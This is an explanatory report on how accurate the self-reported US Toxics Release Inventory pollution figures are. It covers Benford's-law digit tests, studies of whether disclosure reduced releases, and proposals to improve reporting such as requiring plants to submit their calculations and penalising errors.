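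Figures for chemicals in wastewater look more accurate, except those for acids, where the errors were mostly overestimates. None of these studies tested the figures for land disposal, the largest part of the inventory by weight, and most listed chemicals have never had a test like Houston's. Researchers also tend to measure where they already suspect a problem, so the average TRI figure is probably less wrong than the ones they have checked.

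## Can misreporting be detected from the figures alone?

Instruments outside a plant are expensive and cover few chemicals, so several researchers have looked for signs of misreporting in the published figures. They mostly rely on Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many sets of numbers, and which lets them test thousands of forms without visiting a site. The method can pick out figures that people invented or rounded heavily, but not figures that are all understated by the same proportion. This is a serious weakness, because the measurements around Houston suggest that many plants understate their releases several-fold.

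### Benford's law

In many sets of numbers, the first digit d occurs with this frequency:

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers begin with 1, 17.6% with 2, and 4.6% with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb described the pattern in 1881, and the physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it in 1938.

The reason is easiest to see with a figure that grows. Suppose a factory releases 1,000 pounds of a chemical one year and 10% more each year after that. The figure takes more than seven years to reach 2,000 pounds, and its first digit is 1 until then. But it takes only a little over a year to go from 9,000 to 10,000, while its first digit is 9. The first digit is 1 for 30.1% of the time the figure takes to grow from 1,000 to 10,000.

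Benford's law tends to hold for numbers that range from very small to very large, with no fixed minimum or maximum. It doesn't hold for the heights of American adults in inches, nearly all of which begin with 5, 6 or 7. *The Effective Use of Benford's Law to Assist in Detecting Fraud* (Irwin, 2015) summarises mathematical results showing that repeatedly multiplying or dividing random quantities brings the results closer to the pattern, as does pooling samples from many different distributions. Both apply to the TRI, since plants calculate many of their releases by multiplication and the database combines hundreds of chemicals from sites of every size.

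People who make up numbers may choose round amounts such as 5,000 or use the nine possible first digits too evenly. *Detecting Evidence of Non-Compliance in Self-Reported Pollution Emissions Data* (Dumas and Devine, 2000) therefore proposed that environmental regulators borrow the test from accounting firms, which were starting to use it to look for fraud, and tried it on air emissions data from North Carolina.

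### How large a departure matters?

No real data set fits the law perfectly, so researchers need a way to decide when the gap is too big to be chance. Irwin, a forensic accountant, used the chi-square test on 7,390 releases to rivers and lakes that South Carolina facilities had reported. Benford's law predicts that 1,301 of these figures should begin with 2, and he counted 1,284. The test squares the difference and divides by the expected count:

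(1,284 − 1,301)² ÷ 1,301 = 0.22

It then adds up the results for all nine digits. By chance alone, the total would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time. Irwin's total was 51.13, with too many figures beginning with 1 and too few beginning with each of the other digits.

Irwin also wrote that the data showed "remarkable conformity" to the law. Data can fail the chi-square test and still follow the law closely, because the chi-square total grows with the number of records. A tenth as many records with the same percentages would have given a total of 5.1 and passed easily. Researchers with large samples therefore often prefer the mean absolute deviation, which is the average gap between the observed and expected shares. Mark Nigrini, an accounting professor, counts an average gap of up to 0.6 percentage points as close conformity for first digits.

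Irwin speculated that someone might have a reason to write 1,999 pounds instead of 2,000. But his data covered 496 sites over many years, with about 15 figures per site, and the chi-square test treats each figure as independent. A plant that releases about 1,200 pounds every year adds another figure starting with 1 each time it files, so a few dozen plants with steady releases could distort the result without misreporting anything.

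### Lead and nitric acid

The best-known study of this kind, De Marchi and Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), used air-monitor readings as well as digit analysis. It tested whether the fall in reported releases during the 1990s, which it put at 48%, was real. For 12 chemicals, it compared readings from EPA's network of more than 5,000 air-monitoring stations with the air releases that plants within 50 kilometres reported. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones.

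Comparing trends this way avoids converting a concentration into pounds, but it misses any error that stays constant. If a plant always reports half of what it emits and then cuts its emissions by 40%, its reported figure and its contribution to the monitor reading both fall by 40%. A mismatch suggests that the error has changed, for example because the plant switched to a calculation method that gives lower figures.

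A mismatch can also arise when every report is accurate, because a monitor picks up pollution from other sources. If the reporting plants supply a fifth of the chemical at a monitor and halve their emissions, the reading falls by only 10%. With plants up to 50 kilometres away, other sources could easily affect the comparison. The monitor comparison gives good reason to doubt that releases fell as much as plants reported, but only a rough idea of how much they did fall.

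De Marchi and Hamilton used monitor readings to check whether Benford's law was a reasonable standard for the digit test. If the first digits of the readings for a chemical became steadily less common from 1 to 9, they expected the reported releases to follow a similar pattern. The reported releases of lead and nitric acid did not, so they concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates of their air emissions for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

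Currie and Schmieder cite the study as evidence that plants underreported both. But an odd pattern of digits doesn't show whether the figures are too high or too low, so any evidence of underreporting has to come from the monitors.

### Innocent reasons for odd digits

Monitor readings are an imperfect check on the reported figures, because several features of TRI reporting can change the figures' first digits without affecting the readings.

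Honest rounding can make figures depart from Benford's law, especially when the amounts are small. Plants could report most releases in whole pounds. Suppose the true releases between 1 and 10 pounds follow Benford's law exactly, and every plant rounds to the nearest pound. Releases from 1.5 to 2 pounds are then reported as 2, while only the few above 9.5 pounds gain a first digit of 1, by becoming 10. The share of figures beginning with 1 falls from 30.1% to 19.8%, and 2 becomes the most common first digit, at 22.2%. A few hundred such figures would probably fail a chi-square test. The instructions also allowed rounding to two significant digits, which has almost no effect because it changes the first digit only in cases such as 996 becoming 1,000.

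Range codes can distort the distribution of first digits more. For small releases, a plant could tick a range instead of giving a number. If an analyst replaces the range 11 to 499 pounds with its midpoint, 255, the recorded release for every plant that ticked it begins with 2.

Reporting thresholds can also distort the digits. A plant that cleans metal parts may lose nearly all its solvent to the air. If it uses 11,000 pounds a year, it reports a release just under that, and the figure begins with 1. If it uses 9,000 pounds, it is below the threshold and files nothing, so its release, which would begin with 8 or 9, never enters the database. If enough plants are like this, too many of the figures for that solvent will begin with 1.

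### Why did the lead figures improve?

These features matter for lead because EPA's *Lead and Lead Compounds; Lowering of Reporting Thresholds* (2001), which set the 100-pound threshold, changed several of them at once. It covered all lead except that in stainless steel, brass and bronze alloys. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, treated the rule as an experiment. They used Benford's law to compare figures for lead emissions and off-site transfers from before and after the rule, and found that accuracy had improved significantly.

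This puzzled the researchers because a company that weighed only the costs and risks would have misreported more. The rule came with stricter requirements to reduce lead pollution, which should have made an honest figure more costly to report, and the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting both seemed to have fallen.

Zahran and colleagues built a model of a company's reporting decision to explain why the opposite happened. They argue that companies may have invested in staff and systems to meet the rule's requirements, which would have made accurate reporting easier. The public was also becoming more aware of the dangers of lead. Both explanations are plausible. A plant that has to start tracking lead at 100 pounds a year instead of 10,000 needs much better records, and it can also use them to estimate its releases.

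But the rule could also have brought the digits closer to Benford's law without making any plant's estimate more accurate. EPA's *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals and Chemical Categories Overview* explains that a facility over the new 100-pound threshold could no longer use range codes for its lead releases, or round them to whole numbers and two significant digits. It had to report as precisely as its data supported, and it could no longer file the short form. The thousands of facilities that began reporting lead in 2001 also added many small releases, and a wider spread of sizes usually fits Benford's law better.

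A plant that estimated 1.6 pounds of lead in both years might have reported 2 pounds before the rule and 1.6 after it. Its first digit changes from 2 to 1, which Benford's law predicts should be more common, although the estimate is the same. The new figure is slightly more accurate, but the difference wouldn't matter to anyone living nearby. The closer fit to Benford's law is strong evidence of better estimates only if it remains after rounding the later figures in the old way and leaving out plants that had never filed before.

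### The floodplain study

Osiecki, Hussaini and colleagues (2024) report the most favourable result, in *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law*. They were interested in what floods might wash out of industrial sites, and wanted to know whether emergency planners could trust the TRI. They added up all on-site and off-site chemical releases to air, water and land for each of 7,684 sites in places with declared flood disasters. The totals ranged from 1 pound to 886 million pounds.

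The totals fitted the law well. The average gap for first digits was about 0.35 percentage points, comfortably within Nigrini's limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0.0006, which its own result of 0.00345 would fail, but this must be a misprint for 0.006.) The second digits also fitted. Of the 90 pairs of leading digits, from 10 to 99, only one deviated from the law by more than the researchers' cut-off, which could easily be chance. They concluded that the fit indicated "a lack of widespread data errors or manipulation", but added that it didn't confirm that any individual figure was reliable.

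This doesn't contradict the finding on lead and nitric acid, because adding up all the chemicals hides problems in the figures for any one of them. If a site releases 41,300 pounds of solvent and reports an invented 500 pounds of lead, the total is 41,800 pounds, which has the same first two digits as the solvent figure alone.

The larger problem is that a good fit to Benford's law doesn't rule out widespread errors. In 1961 the mathematician Roger Pinkham proved that the law is the only first-digit pattern that stays the same when all the figures are multiplied by a constant. The law therefore works equally well in pounds and kilograms, but for the same reason, figures that fit it would still fit if every plant reported only a fifth of its releases.

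Suppose that true releases follow Benford's law and every plant in the country reports exactly one-fifth of what it releases. A reported figure of 1,000 to 1,999 pounds then stands for a true release of 5,000 to just under 10,000, so the reports that begin with 1 are those from plants whose true releases begin with 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9. These five digits have a combined share of 7.9 + 6.7 + 5.8 + 5.1 + 4.6 = 30.1%. The other digits work out too:

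| Reported figure begins with | True release begins with | Share of plants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 30.1% |
| 2 | 10 to 14 | 17.6% |
| 3 | 15 to 19 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 20 to 24 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 25 to 29 | 7.9% |
| 6 | 30 to 34 | 6.7% |
| 7 | 35 to 39 | 5.8% |
| 8 | 40 to 44 | 5.1% |
| 9 | 45 to 49 | 4.6% |

The reported figures fit Benford's law perfectly, and 80% of the pollution is missing.

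The figures will still follow Benford's law if plants make different errors, as long as the size of the error is unrelated to the digits of the true release. One plant could report a fifth of its releases, another half, and another double. Emission factors that are systematically too low produce this kind of error. Multiplying by an unreliable factor may even improve the fit, because repeated multiplication is one of the processes that produce the pattern.

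The test is no better at detecting a false decline. If actual releases stayed constant, but every plant reported accurately one year and reported only a fifth of its releases the next, the reported total would fall by 80% and the digits in both years would still pass the test. Osiecki and colleagues have reasonable evidence that plants aren't inventing or crudely rounding their totals on a large scale, but almost none about whether the totals are too low.

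### Deliberate manipulation

A company that invents its figures could also make them follow Benford's law. In *Robust inference under Benford's law*, Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) study this problem in customs declarations, where a trader who knows about the law can fabricate values that fit it. They designed tests to catch such traders, but claim only that the tests point to cases that need more checks, not that they identify fabrication with certainty. A plant manager would hardly need to fabricate values this way, because choosing a lower emission factor gives a smaller figure whose digits still look natural.

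Digit tests are therefore most useful for deciding where to investigate. Irwin suggested that EPA's Inspector General use them this way, and noted that the agency's screening checks did not include Benford's law. A chemical or industry with unusual digit patterns would be a sensible place to start asking plants for their calculations.

Misreporting can be easier to detect when researchers know which figure a reporter would want to avoid. UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis* describes a study of American water systems, which report lead levels under a separate law. A system that reports more than 0.015 milligrams per litre must take expensive corrective steps and notify the public, and one above 0.005 must keep testing frequently. Before the crisis in Flint, Michigan, was declared an emergency in 2016, about 3% of medium-sized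 systems and 0.5% of small ones reported a level exactly at a federal threshold, but these clusters almost vanished afterwards.

Thresholds are often round numbers, so honest rounding can also produce clusters there. Tihitina Andarge, one of the economists behind the study, said that older methods could mistake rounding for manipulation, while theirs separates the two. Honest rounding should also produce clusters at round numbers with no legal significance. The economists did not allege deliberate fraud, but the timing makes it hard to believe that all the clusters were innocent.

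The same approach would be difficult to use on the TRI's reporting thresholds. A water system that reports a level just under the limit still appears in the data, but a factory that claims to have used 9,900 pounds of solvent doesn't file a form, so there is no cluster of suspicious figures to find.

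## Did publication reduce real pollution?

American manufacturers' reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, and at least part of that drop in pollution was probably real. The cause is harder to determine, because nobody kept national records of toxic releases before the inventory began, and Congress and the states were tightening pollution rules during the same years. Publication seems to have helped mainly by giving managers and regulators numbers to act on. There is weaker evidence for the better-known explanation, that investors punished the worst polluters.

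### The trend on a constant list

Graham and Miller put the fall in releases at 46% over those 11 years, counting only the core chemicals and the industries that had reported from the start. Releases dropped by 37% between 1988 and 1993, by another 10% over the next five years, and by 4% from 1998 to 1999. Meanwhile, manufacturers' total waste rose slowly. EPA officials suggested that the decline slowed because companies had made the cheap, quick changes first, and because the booming economy of the 1990s raised production.

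Industries varied widely around the average. Chemical makers, the largest source in 1988, cut their releases by 56%. Steel mills, smelters and other primary metal producers cut theirs by only 8%, and food and drink companies reported an increase of 62%.

EPA's newest analysis, for 2023, shows further declines:

| Period | Who is included | Change in reported releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1999 | Original manufacturing industries | −46% |
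| 1998–2023 | All reporting industries | −54% |
| 2014–2023 | All except natural gas processing | −21% |
| 2014–2023 | Manufacturing only | −15% |

The first two rows can't be read as one long decline, because mines and power stations only started reporting for 1998. In 1999, 108 metal mines reported 4.0 billion pounds of releases, more than all industries combined report now. The later totals therefore depend heavily on how much waste mines put on land. EPA's *Trends in Releases* names reduced land disposal by metal mines as the main contributor to the 21% fall between 2013 and 2022.

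Power stations have similarly influenced the air figures. EPA reports that they cut air releases by 138 million pounds between 2014 and 2023, equal to more than half of the fall for all industries. Only stations that burn coal or oil have to report, so if a gas-fired station replaces one of them, the old station's releases disappear from the inventory. The air probably does get cleaner, but a utility may close a coal plant because gas is cheaper, not because the plant's releases were published.

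If publication itself had a large effect, it should be easiest to see in the few years after 1989, when the figures were new and manufacturers' releases were falling fastest.

### The first totals

In 1985 Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman from California, estimated that 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals went into the country's air each year. He later recalled that industry "went haywire" and denounced the figure as environmental paranoia. Companies' own first reports put the total at 2.7 billion pounds, more than 30 times his estimate, though the two figures may not have covered exactly the same chemicals.

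The figures also surprised people inside the companies. Graham and Miller explain that executives had to add up the releases and sign the reports, so many managers saw the pollution from all their plants together for the first time. A company that discovers it is losing thousands of pounds of solvent may want to fix the leak just to save money.

Newspapers soon turned the data into rankings. Bui and Mayer, in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, counted more than 430 reports about the inventory in major newspapers between 1988 and 1995. The Los Angeles Times printed a list of "Leaders in Toxic Releases" with the names and addresses of the plants. According to Graham and Miller, executives who responded to such lists mostly wanted to be off them by the following year. They therefore preferred quick measures, such as better maintenance, new cleaning procedures and simple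 substitutions, over redesigning a product or process.

That account fits the timing well, since releases fell steeply at first and then slowly as the quick fixes ran out. But companies would also make the cheapest changes first if they were responding to a new law, and some of the early drop came from better estimates and other changes on paper. The timing is therefore only mild evidence that publicity caused the decline.

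### Did investors punish polluters?

Publishing a figure changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. *Environmental Regulation vs. Environmental Information* (Harrison and Antweiler, 1999) covers the groups that might put direct pressure on a polluter, including customers, workers, people who bring lawsuits, government officials, investors, lenders and insurers. Economists have studied investors most closely, because share prices react quickly to news and are public.

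The usual method is an event study. The researcher estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then looks at the day of the announcement:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market that day

If a company's shares usually move in line with the market, and they fall by 1.7% when the market falls by 1%, their abnormal return is −0.7%.

Hamilton (1995) found that companies with large reported releases were more likely to appear in the news, and that companies in the inventory lost stock-market value when EPA published the first data. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that companies with more negative coverage cut their emissions more than their peers over the next three years. Khanna and colleagues (1998) followed chemical companies through several years of announcements and found that investors penalised those whose performance got worse and rewarded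 those that improved. The penalised companies then reduced their on-site releases but sent more waste to other sites, which can make a plant's own figures look better without reducing pollution overall.

Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, looked for the same effect among oil companies that owned refineries. On June 19, 1989, the day of the first announcement, their average abnormal return was −0.7% (standard error 0.3%), equivalent to a $7 million loss for a company worth $1 billion. The result is statistically significant and agrees with the earlier studies.

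However, Bui noticed that all these studies calculated significance as if each company's abnormal return were independent, although every company had its event on the same day. Any other news that day could have moved many of the shares together. On the day of the 1990 announcement, for example, the reporting oil companies had *positive* abnormal returns. OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, had just announced a price increase.

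A small correlation between companies makes a surprisingly large difference. Suppose there are 50 companies, and the abnormal return of each typically varies by 2% from day to day. If they vary independently, most of the movements cancel out, and the average varies by only:

2% ÷ √50 = 0.28%

A fall of 0.7% is then two and a half times the normal variation. But if the correlation between any two companies is 0.1, the average varies by:

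2% × √((1 + 49 × 0.1) ÷ 50) = 0.69%

The same fall of 0.7% is now unremarkable.

When Bui allowed for this by treating the reporting companies as a single portfolio, the evidence for a stock-market penalty almost disappeared. Of the 50 trading days around the announcements, only four had abnormal returns significant at the 5% level, two positive and two negative. Chance alone would produce two or three. The test also did not show that companies whose releases had risen did worse than those whose releases had fallen.

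This is a serious problem for the earlier studies, but it doesn't prove that investors ignored the inventory. Oil shares move so much with the oil price that a small reaction to pollution data would be hard to detect, and Bui did not repeat the analysis for other industries.

There is another reason to doubt that share prices caused most of the improvement. *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) followed thousands of plants after EPA lengthened the list of reportable chemicals, and found that plants owned by privately held companies improved more than those owned by publicly traded ones. If shareholders had been the main source of pressure, one would expect the opposite.

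Plants near their company's headquarters also improved more than distant ones. Doshi and colleagues had predicted this because senior managers belong to the local community and can send expertise to a nearby plant more easily. In the abstract of their draft, they write that smaller plants improved faster, but in the introduction they write that larger ones did. Every plant in the study had to disclose, so the comparison can show which ones responded most but not how much they would have improved without disclosure.

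### Did the neighbours react?

Residents had a more personal reason than investors to care about the figures, and house prices offer one way to see whether they did.

Sanders (2012), in *Toxic Assets*, studied how house prices responded when power stations, mines and several other industries were added to the inventory. EPA published their first figures, for 1998, in May 2000, and the reported national total nearly tripled to 7.3 billion pounds. The power stations were already operating in view of their neighbours, so only the available information had changed. Using data from more than 1,000 zip codes, Sanders compared prices in places with and without newly reporting plants. Median prices in the affected areas fell by 2–3%, and fell most where the newly reported releases were largest.

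Bui and Mayer found no such effect when they studied the inventory's early years in Massachusetts. House prices did not respond to the first published figures or to the reductions that followed. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 0.5%, even where reported releases had fallen a lot. Residents may have already known about the pollution, so Bui and Mayer also tested whether prices had moved before the announcements and whether they reacted more in places where many people read newspapers. They found no effect in either test.

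The two results are compatible if people react to a large surprise but pay little attention to ordinary yearly changes. Zip codes may also be too big to show effects close to a plant. In Philadelphia, Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari found that prices fell around the time of the first data release, but only for homes a quarter to half a mile from a reporting plant. Oddly, they found no effect on closer homes, and Sanders warns that the fall may reflect background trends in the housing market.

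Even when prices fall, the plant doesn't bear the loss. Bui and Mayer point out that a manufacturer may benefit, because it can buy neighbouring land more cheaply if it wants to expand. To make the plant cut its releases, residents have to organise, complain to officials or sue, and each resident has an incentive to leave that work to others.

The evidence that communities did this is mixed. In Massachusetts, reductions were larger in zip codes with more expensive houses, but were unrelated to the political factors that should help a community organise. A national study by Hamilton, which Harrison and Antweiler summarise, found a link between voter turnout and the reductions from 1988 to 1991, but no significant effect of property values, education or race. Richer places may therefore have done better in some other studies because their residents were more politically active.

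### How much did ordinary regulation do?

There are no figures for releases before the inventory began, so its effect can't be tested with a simple before-and-after comparison. Researchers usually discard the 1987 data as well, because companies were still learning how to report. If releases had already been falling by 5% a year before the inventory and had continued to do so, they would have been 43% lower in 1999 than in 1988, which is close to the actual fall. The real decline was steeper at the start, so it didn't follow exactly that pattern, but the earlier trend is unknown.

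Other policies were changing too. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 required new controls on toxic air pollution, which made up more than half of manufacturers' reported releases. Air releases fell by 61% between 1988 and 1999. They fell every year, including the first two, before the amendments could have had much effect, so the law can't account for the whole decline. EPA also ran a voluntary programme called 33/50, which asked companies to cut releases of 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995.

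Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the national fall in releases to rivers and other surface water between 1988 and 1999. Graham and Miller report that one closed, one cut production because demand was weak, and one installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with EPA. None of these explanations involves bad publicity.

#### Refineries

Bui's refinery study is the most direct attempt to separate the effects of disclosure from those of regulation. It links each refinery's toxic releases to confidential census data on its production and pollution control spending. Its main measure is annual pounds released per barrel of daily capacity, which averaged 8.7.

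Refineries already faced strict rules on ordinary air pollutants such as sulphur dioxide and soot. Counties that failed the national standards for these pollutants had to impose even stricter rules, whatever their toxic releases were. Refineries in those counties released 2.62 pounds less toxic material per barrel of capacity, a difference of about 30% of the average, after Bui allowed for how much they had released at the start. Refineries that spent more on running their controls for ordinary air pollutants also had lower toxic air releases. Bui concludes that much of the toxic reduction was a by-product of rules aimed at other pollutants, though a one-standard-deviation increase in this spending, which is a large difference between refineries, lowered toxic air releases by only an estimated 2.7–7.5%.

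Some states went beyond the federal inventory by setting a statewide target for reducing toxic releases. After a state set a target, its refineries released 10 to 14 pounds less per barrel of capacity than refineries elsewhere. That effect is larger than the average refinery's entire release, so it can't apply to a typical plant. But states with targets started with unusually dirty refineries, which released more than 50 pounds per barrel of capacity and so had more room for a fall of this size. Extra reporting requirements and technical help from a state, without a target, made no significant difference.

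This suggests that publication can work indirectly. A state can hardly set a target for releases that nobody has counted, and the inventory gave officials a baseline and a way to track progress. According to Graham and Miller, the first totals also gave momentum to the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. Disclosure may therefore have contributed to reductions credited to the Act, by helping to produce the law. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, which covers a wider set of cases, similarly finds that disclosure rules work best through legal mechanisms and that persuasion and economic pressure do little.

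#### Canada

Canada created its own inventory, the National Pollutant Release Inventory, in 1993. It also relies on companies' own figures, with little oversight. Reported releases fell by 36% in the first three years, which supporters could easily have presented as a second success for disclosure.

Harrison and Antweiler instead attribute most of the reductions to traditional regulation. They call the evidence that the Canadian inventory led companies to make voluntary cuts "rather weak". Even the remaining reductions, they say, may have come from regulatory rather than market pressure, for example if companies made cuts because they expected new rules. They also found signs that companies were moving pollution from one medium to another and shifting towards more toxic substances, which a total in tonnes would not show.

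Canada has different laws and industries, so its result can't establish how much of the American decline was due to the inventory. But it shows that reported releases can fall quickly after an inventory begins, even when most of the fall has another cause.

### Was the fall physical?

Reported pollution can fall under any of the explanations above, and a real reduction can have several causes. Refineries are a good industry for distinguishing real reductions from those on paper, because more than 90% of their input is crude oil, which leaves little scope to replace listed chemicals with unlisted ones.

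The refineries in Bui's study reported about 40% less toxic air pollution in 1995 than in 1988. Bui first checked whether refineries had produced less, but American refinery output rose from 14.6 million barrels a day in 1987 to 16.0 million in 1995. Refineries had also shifted towards petrol and jet fuel, which should have increased their releases. Between 1987 and 1992, the average refinery used more of three important groups of toxic materials, yet reported releasing less of them. Reported toxic water pollution rose by more than half, but that increase was less than 3 million pounds, while reported toxic air pollution fell by about 42 million pounds.

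Bui concludes that the improvement was real. The production figures rule out the most obvious alternative explanations, but the refineries calculated their own release figures and could have changed their methods. The link between the improvement and spending on pollution controls makes a change in method less likely to be the whole explanation, since changing a formula costs almost nothing and buying and running equipment should reduce emissions.

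Harrison and Antweiler point out that deliberate underreporting would make the reported level too low without necessarily creating a false decline. A company that wants to look clean could understate its releases from the first year, and it has no obvious reason to start with an honest figure and lie a little more each year. Their argument works less well for innocent changes in method, which can easily lower the figures over time. Air monitor readings also suggest that for some chemicals the real decline was smaller than the reported one.

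#### Infant health

Birth and death records, which the companies don't control, offer another check. Currie and Schmieder compared these records with the toxic air releases reported in each county from 1988 to 1999. They focused on babies born in January because most of each pregnancy fell in the previous calendar year, and the inventory covers releases by calendar year. For rarer outcomes such as infant death, they added births in February and March. The sample covered about 75% of American births, mostly in urban counties.

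Counties with factories differ from counties without them in many ways, so Currie and Schmieder looked at changes within each county over time. They also controlled for national trends and for the mothers' age, education, smoking and drinking. In years with higher reported releases, babies tended to be born slightly earlier and weigh slightly less. An extra 1,000 pounds of toluene per square mile was associated with a pregnancy about four hours shorter and a baby 3.2 grams lighter. These average differences were tiny, but the effects on the number of very small babies and on infant deaths were more substantial.

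Two comparisons make it less likely that the pattern came from the local economy. A boom could have produced it by raising factory output and changing people's lives at the same time. But chemicals known to harm development had much larger estimated effects than other listed chemicals, although releases of both rise and fall with production. Leaks and other releases near the ground also did more harm than releases from tall stacks, which travel further and are more likely to have passed through pollution controls.

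Reported toluene releases fell from an average of 340 pounds per square mile to about 75. Currie and Schmieder estimate that this decline explains 3.2% of the fall in infant mortality in these counties, or about 220 fewer deaths in 2000. Adding cadmium and lead brings the share to 3.9%. The abstract names epichlorohydrin instead of lead, but the numbers of deaths in the text add up to 3.9% with lead. The lead estimate is doubtful because the main analysis found an effect on infant deaths with the wrong sign and a very large margin of error, but lead accounts for only nine of the avoided deaths.

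These results are hard to explain if the reported changes happened only on paper, because changing an emission factor doesn't improve infant health. But the results could hold even if the reported figures were inaccurate. Suppose every plant reports only a fifth of its releases. A real fall of 1,000 pounds then appears as a fall of 200, and each reported pound seems to do five times as much harm. Multiplying the reported fall by the estimated harm per pound still gives the correct number of deaths. The estimate of lives saved would therefore be right as long as the understatement was constant, even though the inventory would greatly understate pollution.

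Random errors in the reports are more of a problem because they hide real effects. Sanders describes a later study by Currie and colleagues that found no significant effect on infant health when it used the reported amounts, but large effects when it used plant openings and closings instead. That suggests the yearly figures are noisy and makes the 3.9% figure less certain. The health evidence therefore supports the view that toxic pollution really fell, but it doesn't show that it fell by 46% or that publication was the reason.

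### Who makes the figures usable?

To judge the danger of a release reported in pounds, people need to know how toxic the chemical is, how far it travels and how many people breathe it. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* contrasts this with the stock market, where professional analysts study company reports and investors actively look for information. Hardly anyone searches for data on the local chemical plant, and those who do need someone to interpret it.

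At first, journalists and campaign groups did this by hand. In April 1998 Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, launched Scorecard, a website that did it automatically. Bill Pease, a toxicologist who worked on the site, had previously been at the University of California, Berkeley, where members of the public kept asking him to explain the government's data. The site cost about $450,000 to set up. Visitors could type in a zip code, see the local polluters and the known effects of their chemicals, and send a ready-written fax or email to the company's president.

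Scorecard could sort the inventory's data in 40 ways. A small release of a highly toxic chemical could now rank above a larger release of a less toxic one, which gave companies a reason to consider toxicity as well as total pounds. The risk scores were controversial. Graham and Miller report that almost immediately after the launch, Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers' Association, warned its members that they would have to make further cuts.

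The industry clearly took the Scorecard website seriously, but the site's effect on pollution is unknown. Manufacturers' releases fell by 4% between 1998 and 1999, twice the average yearly fall over the previous five years. One year of data is far too little to tell whether Scorecard contributed to the drop.

EPA has played this role too. For more than two decades it published estimates of the cancer risk from air pollution, based on emissions data and on how the chemicals spread and how dangerous they are. In 2023 Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American non-profit, used these estimates to map plants that emitted ethylene oxide. More than 14 million people lived within five miles of one. The maps highlighted 23 sterilisation plants that EPA had linked to elevated cancer risk, and campaigners used the maps to press for tighter limits on the gas.

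In August, Mulkey (2026) reported in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that EPA had left the cancer-risk estimates out of its latest national air pollution data. The agency still publishes the raw emissions figures. Specialists can use these to model the risk themselves, but most residents can't. By weight alone, a steriliser that emits a few hundred pounds of ethylene oxide looks harmless beside a paper mill that emits a million pounds of methanol.

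## What has made self-reported pollution figures more accurate?

An experiment in India provides the strongest evidence on how to improve the kind of release figures used to map cancer risk. It changed who chose and paid the auditors of industrial plants. False readings fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest plants then cut their pollution. The American evidence is more limited but consistent with this, as penalties seem to have little effect unless someone can find out what a plant actually released.

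### Showing the working

The cheapest remedy is to make plants submit their calculations along with their emissions figures. TRI facilities already have to keep these calculations, so submitting them should add little cost. Oregon requires them for its own emissions records, and state engineers check them. J.R. Giska, one of those engineers, told ProPublica that the state reviews companies' data "at a level that the TRI reporting does not even come close to". His department doesn't usually consult the federal database because it has found discrepancies there.

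A reviewer who sees the inputs and outputs in a plant's calculations can spot errors that can't be detected from the total alone, such as when Boeing in Portland forgot to subtract the chromium that stayed on its products.

The method is limited because a correct calculation can start from a false assumption, such as that a torn filter still works as well as it did when intact. Boeing's error is also only one case, so it can't show how much more accurate Oregon's figures are on average.

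The main drawback of reviewing the forms is the time it takes. EPA could limit that time by checking a random sample of TRI forms, which would still give every plant some reason to get its calculations right.

Other changes would also take little effort. Scott Throwe, a former senior member of EPA's enforcement staff, suggested restricting the emission factors the agency knows are unreliable and reconsidering how often facilities can alter their forms. Limiting revisions is riskier because it could also block honest corrections. EPA could also have facilities report hexavalent chromium, the carcinogenic kind, separately. An EPA employee told ProPublica that nobody at the agency seemed to oppose this, and that the difficulty was getting all facilities to provide the estimates.

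Oregon's system exists partly because campaigners gave up on the federal one. Mary Peveto, founder of Neighbors for Clean Air, saw little point in trying to make EPA improve its data, so she and other activists pressed the state to build its own database under a new law, Cleaner Air Oregon.

### Penalties

A fine deters a false figure only if the company thinks somebody might discover the error:

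expected penalty = fine × chance of detection

Suppose a proper stack test costs a plant $5,000 and the fine for an error EPA discovers is $24,467, as in the 2017 version of its penalty policy. If the chance of detection is 1%, the expected penalty is about $245, and a company that cares only about money will skip the test. Testing would save the company money only if EPA raised the fine to more than $500,000 or the chance of detection to more than one in five.

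*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011) provides some evidence that detection matters. Bui followed 7,157 manufacturing facilities from 1988 to 2003, when many states ran pollution prevention programmes. Some programmes fined companies for failing to report, charged filing fees, or offered free technical advice. States adopted their programmes at different times, so Bui could estimate how a facility's reported releases changed after adoption, allowing for national trends and lasting differences between facilities.

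Across all chemicals, the penalties for not reporting had no significant effect on reported releases. But they strongly reduced reported releases of air pollutants that the Clean Air Act already covered, which made up 39% of the average facility's releases by weight. Reported releases of other chemicals in the voluntary 33/50 programme also fell, but these amounted to only about 92 pounds a year at the average facility. Bui attributes both declines to easier monitoring, which gave regulators a better chance of noticing a missing form or an understated figure.

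Filing fees had the opposite effect. In states that adopted their programmes before 1990, facilities reported higher releases when they had to pay a fee. A fee seems unlikely to make a plant pollute more. Bui suggests that companies expected closer scrutiny because the fee came with a summary of their pollution for state officials. Such companies may prefer to report too much, since regulators are less likely to punish an overestimate.

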